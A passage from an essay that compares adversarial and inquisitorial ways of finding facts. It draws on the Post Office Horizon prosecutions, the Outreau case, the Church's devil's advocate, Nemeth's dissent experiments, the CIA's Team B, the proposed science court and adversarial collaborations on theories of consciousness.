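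Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She had a barrister and a computer expert, and a jury heard both sides. Her expert could suggest ways Horizon might have failed, but he had very limited access to the data that could have shown whether it had. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had known of faults in Horizon and had not mentioned them in his evidence to the courts. The Post Office did not tell Misra about this advice for years.

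Her trial had every usual feature of adversarial procedure except equal access to the facts. Her lawyer could ask the witness whether Horizon had faults, but because evidence had not been brought out, he could not confront the witness with a record of one. A confident answer was therefore enough to settle the question, and the error was almost impossible to expose.

Horizon's usual accuracy was also easy to misinterpret, because many of the shortfalls it reported could still be false. To take invented figures, suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and that the system creates a large false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is then right 99.99 per cent of the time but creates 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 12, half the people under suspicion are innocent. The jury needs to know how often a reported shortfall is false,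 and the system's general reliability is a poor guide to that.

A single defendant could not work this out because she saw only her own shortfall, while the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare hundreds of branches. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, often after the Post Office offered to drop a charge of theft, so nobody tested the evidence against them at trial.

### The same question nine years later

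Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a civil action against the Post Office, and a commercial funder paid for it. The High Court managed their claims together under an order from March 2017. The judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in December 2019 that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults and the years in which they occurred.

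Both the claimants and the Post Office had an expert. The claimants' expert could study Fujitsu's records of known faults, so their lawyers could ask the Post Office's witnesses about particular faults on particular dates. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, conclude that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful expert and factual evidence. They were the claimants' barristers and had just won, but the contrast with Misra's trial supports their conclusion.

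Even this disclosure was incomplete. In the autumn of 2019, after the hearings had finished, the Post Office's solicitors told the court that a statement about its documents had been wrong. They wrote, in a letter kept by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, that there might be earlier versions of the Known Error Log, Fujitsu's record of faults, that the claimants had never received.

During the trial the Post Office asked the judge to step down, and according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, it spent more than £100 million trying to stop the subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. It settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. Langbein's wealth effect explains much of this, since people who had lost their businesses could not have paid for such a case themselves.

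The two trials are unusually well matched. The country, the computer system and the opponent were the same, and the main technical question was whether Horizon could show a shortfall that did not exist. Misra lost and the claimants won, even though the burden of proof favored Misra. She needed only to raise a reasonable doubt, whereas the claimants had to show that faults were more likely than not.

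Disclosure does not fully explain the result, because the claimants also had money, better expert help, hundreds of similar stories to compare and a professional judge who spent months on the case. But a good expert can do little with records he has not seen, so these other advantages would probably have helped much less without disclosure.

### Clearing the convictions

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an abuse of process. Most of the convicted had still not appealed when a television drama brought the story to a wide audience in January 2024. The government promised that month to legislate (Law Society of Ireland, *Call for review 'computer-is-always-right' law*, 2024). In May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which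 quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

The Act quashed convictions without anyone first examining the individual cases, and ministers accepted that it would probably clear some guilty people too. That may have been justified to end the delay, but it means the number of convictions quashed can't be treated as the number of innocent people convicted.

A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that this volume concentrates on the harm people suffered. Williams also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. He left the detailed reasons for the failed prosecutions to later volumes.

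### Who has to prove that the computer worked?

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed a computer was working unless there is evidence otherwise. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side must prove that it worked.

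A defendant usually needs the fault records to raise the doubt, but the party with the records has little reason to look for them until someone raises that doubt.

It is less clear how many convictions the presumption caused. In Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist reports knowing of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Judges and lawyers may have relied on it without saying so, or simply trusted computers. DIGIT reports the government's view that the Post Office deliberately failed to examine and disclose evidence properly, and that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

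An earlier system gives the government's view some support. Some Post Office branches used a program called Capture between 1992 and 2000, when section 69 was in force, and a 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture was probably faulty too. If the courts decide that Capture led to wrongful convictions, then section 69 did not prevent them. The first Capture case had reached the Court of Appeal by March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

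Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, proposed a different rule. Once a party challenged computer evidence, the court would have to be satisfied that the system was reliable, and could consider how its operator found and fixed errors and whether anyone independent had audited the system. Like the ruling against the silent builder in the earlier example, this rule puts the burden on the party with better access to the facts. It could fail if the operator gave the court only the records that helped its case, so the challenger would still need to see the rest.

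Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025, but fourteen months later the presumption about computers was still in force, and Lord Beamish complained in the House of Lords that the matter had been put in the "too hard to deal with" category, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In the same debate, Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister meant to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for June record no discussion of computer evidence, but they do record the committee's view that its rules cannot decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the committee may be unable to abolish it, though it could perhaps still make parties disclose more about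 their systems.

Under stronger disclosure rules, as under Frankel's, a partisan lawyer may not recognize damaging evidence. English prosecutors must look for material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. According to Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box*, some of the most significant recent failures happened because nobody recognized the importance of material that investigators already had. A defence lawyer who can search the records himself does not depend on the prosecutor to recognize what matters, but access to five million documents would not help him much without money for an expert.

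### A French investigation that nobody stopped

The Outreau case began with the serious sexual abuse of several children by their parents and other adults on a housing estate in Outreau, northern France. In 2001 an investigating judge in nearby Boulogne-sur-Mer took charge of the case. Some of the children and a mother who had admitted her own part accused many more people, including a priest, a bailiff and a taxi driver. Most of those accused spent long periods in prison awaiting trial, and one died there.

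Seventeen people stood trial at Saint-Omer in 2004. The court acquitted seven and convicted ten. Six of the ten appealed, and a Paris court acquitted them all in late 2005. Thirteen innocent people had lost their liberty, as Remiller told the National Assembly in *Question au Gouvernement n° 2816*.

A parliamentary inquiry heard 221 people over more than 200 hours. Its report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2006), describes an investigation that pursued only one line of inquiry. The investigating judge asked repetitive and leading questions, ignored many contradictions and sometimes set aside evidence that favored the suspects. He had accusers confront a suspect as a group, which meant they could influence each other's accounts.

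Although French law required this judge to look for evidence on both sides, he seems to have settled on a theory too early, as Fuller feared. This left him with less reason to look for contrary evidence and the suspects' lawyers with little chance to expose errors. The lawyers had difficulty seeing the file, judges refused their requests for second expert opinions, and some suspects had no lawyer present during questioning or confrontations.

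Several other officials could have stopped the case. A separate judge decided on detention before trial, under a reform meant to provide a second look, but he had only a paper file that he could not master. An appeal chamber reviewed the investigation, but lawyers could make only brief remarks to it in private. The inquiry called the appeal chamber a chamber of confirmation. It also criticized prosecutors for seeking accusations regardless of the consequences, and judges for following one another.

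The case collapsed when the accusers had to testify in public and lawyers for all the accused could question them. At Saint-Omer the mother said that thirteen of the defendants were innocent, then retracted part of that statement. In Paris she again admitted that she had lied. This supports open contest. But in a French trial, unlike an English one, the presiding judge has the file and leads the questioning, so Outreau does not show that the French should hand their trials over to lawyers.

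Open argument also did not work reliably the first time, since the Saint-Omer court still convicted six of the thirteen. It took a second full hearing to acquit those six, and French law had allowed such hearings in these cases only since 2001.

### What else went wrong at Outreau

The inquiry found many causes that have little to do with who leads an investigation. Social services responded late to signs that the children were in danger. Foster mothers shaped the children's statements, and the children had contact with each other as the accusations multiplied. Police without suitable training interviewed sixteen children on a single day. Judges relied far too heavily on experts' opinions about whether children and adults were credible. The press reported a network of prominent local abusers as fact, and the inquiry thought this had affected the children's statements and the decisions to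 keep suspects in prison.

An adversarial system can make similar mistakes. In 1988 an American jury convicted Kelly Michaels, a nursery worker in New Jersey, of abusing children whom investigators had questioned in highly suggestive ways. She spent five years in prison before an appeal court overturned the conviction. Her lawyer had cross-examined witnesses at a long trial, but cross-examination could not undo the effect of the earlier interviews on the children's memories.

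Raoult, a member of the National Assembly, wrote in *Question écrite n° 100299* that the judicial inspectorate had found no fault or error by the investigating judge at Outreau. He thought this looked like magistrates protecting one of their own. It may have been, but André Vallini, who chaired the inquiry, wrote that the courts had apparently followed their rules. If so, disciplining one judge would leave the weakness in place. The inquiry's members unanimously adopted eighty proposals for reform.

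### What chosen cases leave out

People investigated these cases because something had gone badly wrong, or looked as if it had. A single such case can refute a general claim. Misra's trial shows that having a defence lawyer and a defence expert does not guarantee that the jury hears the decisive evidence. Outreau shows that several reviews may add little protection when they all depend on the same file.

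These cases do not show how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the successes. The French parliament does not hold 200 hours of hearings when an investigating judge clears an innocent suspect after a week, and few people hear about it when a British prosecutor discloses a fault record and drops the charge.

Vallini wrote in his foreword that 2,000 of the 20,000 people then in French prisons awaiting trial would probably turn out to be innocent. He did not explain the figure there, and it concerns detention before trial, not wrongful verdicts. There is also no comparable figure from an adversarial country that dealt with similar suspects.

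Horowitz's review of 29 applications came closer to measuring a rate, because he did not choose them for being scandals. But comparing each statement with its supporting file mostly tests what the FBI wrote, and the worst faults in the Page applications were omissions. To find out how often a one-sided hearing misleads the court, a researcher would have to draw applications at random, search everything the FBI knew about each suspect, and ask judges who had not seen the original applications whether they would have granted the warrants.

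## Opposed argument outside the courts

When the FBI asked to monitor Carter Page, nobody had the job of arguing against the request before the judges. For about 350 years, the Catholic Church did have an official whose job was to argue against proposed saints. His title was promoter of the faith, but most people know him as the devil's advocate.

### The devil's advocate

According to *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith* (Gray, 2015), Pope Urban VIII appointed the first permanent promoter, Antonio Cerri, in 1631. The Church was already treating cases for sainthood somewhat like trials, in which two parties argue before an impartial judge. A postulator presented the case for the candidate. Because the candidate was dead and most people interested in the case wanted it to succeed, the Church had to supply the opponent itself.

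Under the Church's legal code of 1917, a promoter checked that the local tribunal examining a candidate for sainthood followed the rules and gathered all the useful evidence. In Rome, the promoter general wrote objections and the candidate's advocate answered them. They debated the candidate's virtue or martyrdom this way three times before the Pope decided.

The promoter did not have a lawyer's duty to win. Gray quotes Noval, a commentator on the code, who wrote that a promoter did his job very well if he admitted, or even moderately praised, what the evidence clearly showed. Noval also wanted him to raise slight difficulties on the main questions, because some would turn out to be serious. In this respect the promoter was more like someone checking a proof for gaps than like the prosecutor in Adams's case.

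*Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) changed the office of promoter of the faith. Bishops had often asked for a simpler process, and historians had shown that the Church needed better ways to assess documents. Officials called relators now prepare a study of each candidate with an outside collaborator. The promoter remains, but now chairs the meeting of theologians and votes with them. Gray points out that nobody at that meeting or the later meeting of cardinals and bishops has the specific duty to argue against the candidate.

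The new procedure is closer to an inquisitorial one, and it has safeguards. Medical experts can reject a supposed miracle, and more than a simple majority of the theologians must approve the candidate. The outside collaborator, whom the postulator proposes, must swear not to hide any gap or difficulty in the case. This oath is much like the duty of disclosure that Frankel wanted to give trial lawyers.

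### More saints, but how many mistakes?

John Paul II canonized 482 saints, according to the Pew Research Center, compared with about 300 in the previous 600 years. In *Martyrs and Confessors*, McCleary and Barro (2022) count beatifications, the stage before canonization. Popes beatified an average of 0.7 non-martyrs a year until 1977, while John Paul II beatified 12 a year. In *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*, Barro and McCleary (2011) took this jump as a sign that standards had fallen markedly.

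The Church made other changes in the same reform, so the larger number of saints doesn't by itself show that unworthy candidates now get through because nobody opposes them. It reduced the number of miracles required at each stage from two to one, and the wait before a case could begin from 50 years to 5. McCleary and Barro also think that John Paul II wanted more saints from outside Europe, partly to answer competition from Pentecostal churches. Counting saints can also overstate the number of decisions, because one decision may cover many people. Pope Francis's first canonization included 813 people whom Ottoman soldiers had killed at Otranto in 1480.

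Even if the whole increase came from removing the opponent, decisions might have become more accurate. Suppose that 60 of every 100 candidates are worthy. The old procedure approves ten, all of them worthy, and passes over the other 50. The new procedure approves 45 worthy candidates and 5 unworthy ones, and passes over 15 worthy ones. It makes 20 mistakes instead of 50, although the Church may think that five unworthy saints are far worse than 50 missing ones.

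Nobody can independently verify holiness, so we cannot settle this from the numbers. A more useful test would be to give a critic with the old promoter's duties a random sample of recent files and count the serious objections he finds that the relators missed.

### Opponents who do not mean it

Businesses and psychologists have borrowed the devil's advocate to improve decisions. One person criticizes a plan before the group adopts it. In a related technique called dialectical inquiry, someone also draws up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group hears a debate between the two plans.

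In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on these techniques, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's plan that nobody criticized. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear, although Valacich and Schwenk later wrote in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research had found both techniques better than unchallenged expert advice.

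An assigned critic may be better than none but worse than someone who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes a test of this by Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, who used a case about compensation. Each participant learned that two other people agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In some groups, another person argued for high compensation, and participants believed either that he meant it or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He gave the same arguments in both versions, using a script the experimenters had written. Participants who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

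*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared how a sincere dissenter and three devil's advocates affected the number and quality of the solutions people produced. One advocate was known to agree with the position he defended, one was known to disagree with it, and one kept his opinion to himself. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

This supports Mill's demand for opponents who believe what they say. But the devil's advocate who agreed with his assigned position had that belief, and he still stimulated less thought than a dissenter who had spoken up on his own. So it seems to matter that nobody told the dissenter to object. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter might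 also change his mind if they answered him well, which gives them a reason to try.

The implications for a judge are less clear. Nemeth's participants already belonged to a majority and had an opinion to defend, and her team measured their thoughts and solutions but did not check whether they reached a correct answer. In the debate experiments about hidden stories and COVID-19, judges became more accurate even though the debaters argued for assigned answers. An assigned opponent can evidently pass on useful facts even if he does little to make people think for themselves.

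### Rival analysts at the CIA

The outsiders who challenged the CIA's view of the Soviet Union in 1976 believed what they argued. They disputed the National Intelligence Estimates, official assessments to which the CIA, the armed services and other departments contributed. A board of presidential advisers thought these estimates played down the growth of Soviet nuclear forces and proposed that outside experts examine the same data.

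According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), William Colby, the director of Central Intelligence, put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed the next year. The board's members helped choose three outside panels, together known as Team B. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), one panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft and another the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, under the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, studied the Soviet leaders' aims.

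Pipes's panel caused most of the trouble. Paul Warnke, an arms control official, complained that all its members had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm" (quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*). The Senate committee also concluded that the choice of members had settled the result in advance. The government's analysts held a wide range of views, but the exercise treated them as doves. Their agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue against famous and articulate opponents.

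The panel accused the CIA of consistently underestimating the Soviet threat. It predicted, for example, that Soviet factories might produce 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, put the real number at 235. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* adds that Soviet arms production stagnated from the mid-1970s, and that the CIA's own estimates of Soviet military spending were too high. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes a later verdict that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong.

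Team B's defenders can fairly reply that it found real faults in how the CIA worked. It criticized analysts for looking at each Soviet weapons program in isolation, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist. The Senate committee also accepted some of the criticisms, and found the official estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful. But a critic can be right that an estimate is poorly reasoned and still replace it with a worse one.

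The exercise was only half of an adversarial procedure, since nobody chose a panel to argue that the Soviet threat was smaller than the CIA thought. The board already believed that the CIA was underestimating the threat, and it picked critics to correct that error. If the CIA was overestimating the threat, the critics could only make the error worse. For example, if the official forecast had been 300 bombers, a president who split the difference between that and Team B's 500 would have expected 400, which is further from the true figure of 235 than the official forecast.

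The technical panels seem to have worked better. The committee reported real give-and-take there, while the argument about Soviet objectives was more heated and less conclusive. This fits the experiments with puzzles, because two engineers can check each other's calculations of a missile's accuracy but cannot check what Soviet leaders want. However, the committee was praising the quality of the discussion and did not try to judge whose estimates were correct.

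Gary Hart, a member of the committee, thought the exercise was little more than cover for a political effort to make the estimates gloomier. He pointed out that government departments could already record their disagreement with an estimate, and often did. The committee still wanted outside critics, but recommended that future panels represent a broad range of opinion. Such panels would be less slanted, but they might lose the sharp disagreement the exercise was supposed to provide, which two panels with opposite leanings would have kept.

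### A court for scientific facts

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, wanted contests between experts to have a neutral judge. He first proposed an institution for scientific judgment in 1967, and a presidential advisory group took up the idea in the 1970s under the name "science court". The court would judge disputes such as whether a power line harms the people who live near it, but elected officials would decide whether to build the line.

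Before any hearing, an advocate for each side would write down the scientific facts he relied on, and his opponent would accept or challenge each one. Only the statements still in dispute would go to a public hearing, where the advocates, who were also scientists, would cross-examine each other in front of a referee. The judges would be scientists from other fields, so they could follow technical arguments without having taken a side. They would then publish their findings of fact. If they found the evidence inconclusive, officials would have to decide on that basis.

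The proposed hearing deals with several objections to ordinary trials. The judges would know much more than the children in Plato's example, and the list of accepted statements could be useful even if the hearing settled nothing. But Physics Today (1976) reported that, as of May 1976, the planners had not yet chosen an issue for a trial run or decided how much of the argument should be in writing.

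The best-known attempt to use the idea came soon afterwards in Minnesota, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the line's health effects, but the two sides could not agree on terms and the court never met. No government set up a permanent science court, so there are no verdicts to check for accuracy.

The Minnesota dispute illustrates one of the main objections, that people seldom disagree only about the facts. A farmer may object to the line because a company is taking his land to benefit people in a distant city. A finding that the line is safe would not resolve that objection, and he has reason to fear that officials would use the finding to dismiss it. Critics such as the physicist Barry Casper doubted that a court could separate the facts from the politics as cleanly as Kantrowitz hoped.

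Another objection is that many scientific disputes are not ready for a verdict. Suppose the best study of a power line finds that illness is 10 per cent more common nearby, with a margin of error of 30 points either way. The line may be harmless or quite dangerous, and only more data, not cross-examination, can narrow that range. Scientists can usually wait for more data, and a formal verdict might make it harder to fund the next study. Kantrowitz could reply that officials must decide whether to build the line anyway, and that a careful statement of what nobody knows would help them more than a quarrel between two experts.

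Scientists who act as advocates may also become more stubborn. The law students in Spamann's exercise began to believe in their assigned side in less than an hour. A scientist who has publicly defended a position, perhaps for months, also has a reputation to protect, and may find it harder to accept contrary evidence.

### Agreeing on the test first

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked how scientists answer each other in journals, conceding as little as possible. He proposed what he called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study and publish the result together, with the help of an arbiter they both trust.

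The main advantage of adversarial collaboration is that each side has to say beforehand what would count against it. Suppose supporters of theory A give a certain brain signal a 90 per cent chance of appearing if A is true, and supporters of theory B give it a 30 per cent chance if B is true. The chance of no signal is then 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B, so if the signal fails to appear, the odds of A against B fall to a seventh of what they were. Without a prior agreement, A's supporters could see the result and then claim that their theory gave the signal only a 50 per cent chance, in which case the odds would fall only to about 0.71 of what they were (0.5 ÷ 0.7).

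Advocates in court argue about what the evidence means after they have seen it. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents do most of their arguing before there is any evidence to interpret, when neither knows which interpretation will help him. A judge who is easily charmed or confused then has less influence on the outcome. Courts can seldom work this way, because they deal with past events and the parties usually know what the evidence is. But in Seema Misra's trial, the experts could have agreed in advance which of Fujitsu's records would reveal a fault in Horizon, and then looked at them together.

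The largest such test so far, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), compared two theories of consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues belonged to the Cogitate Consortium, which took neither side. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the front of the brain plays an important part in this. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find this mainly at the back of the brain.

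The consortium and supporters of both theories registered in advance the design, the conflicting predictions and what each possible result would mean. They then measured the brain activity of 256 people who looked at pictures for varying lengths of time. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was visible. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. The lasting synchronization did not appear, and the second burst was mostly absent. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct, but according to idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), the results challenged core assumptions of both.

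A quarrel followed despite the agreement. The consortium announced its first results in June 2023, and that September more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls 2023 a low point in a debate that had already been acrimonious at times. The signatories objected partly to news reports that made the theory look well tested. They thought the experiment's predictions did not follow from the theory's central claims, so a successful result would have done little to support those claims.

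A serious difficulty for the method is that the obvious people to ask what a theory predicts are its supporters, who may prefer predictions whose failure would do the theory little damage. Their opponents can object before the experiment, but researchers who did not take part are not bound by what the two sides agree.

The theorists who took part did not give up their theories either. The neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded a bet he had made in 1998 with the philosopher David Chalmers, that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* says that the consortium's results supported this concession. But Koch conceded only that the answer had not arrived in time. Stanislas Dehaene, the leading defender of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, went on defending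 their views, although both, like Koch, are listed as authors on Ferrante and colleagues' paper.

Kahneman's own collaborations had mixed results. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, published joint experiments on an error in judging probabilities, but they still disagreed about what the results meant. He had more success with a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed Killingsworth's data, again with Mellers's help, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off at about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth of people and kept rising for most others. Both men had been partly right, which probably made it easier for each to revise his conclusion.

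It may be unreasonable to expect someone who has spent thirty years on a theory to abandon it after one experiment, and he may be right to keep it if other evidence supports it. Mill expected free discussion to do more for calm bystanders than for the people arguing, and adversarial collaboration may work the same way. A student choosing between the two theories of consciousness can now look up which predictions their supporters made and which ones failed.
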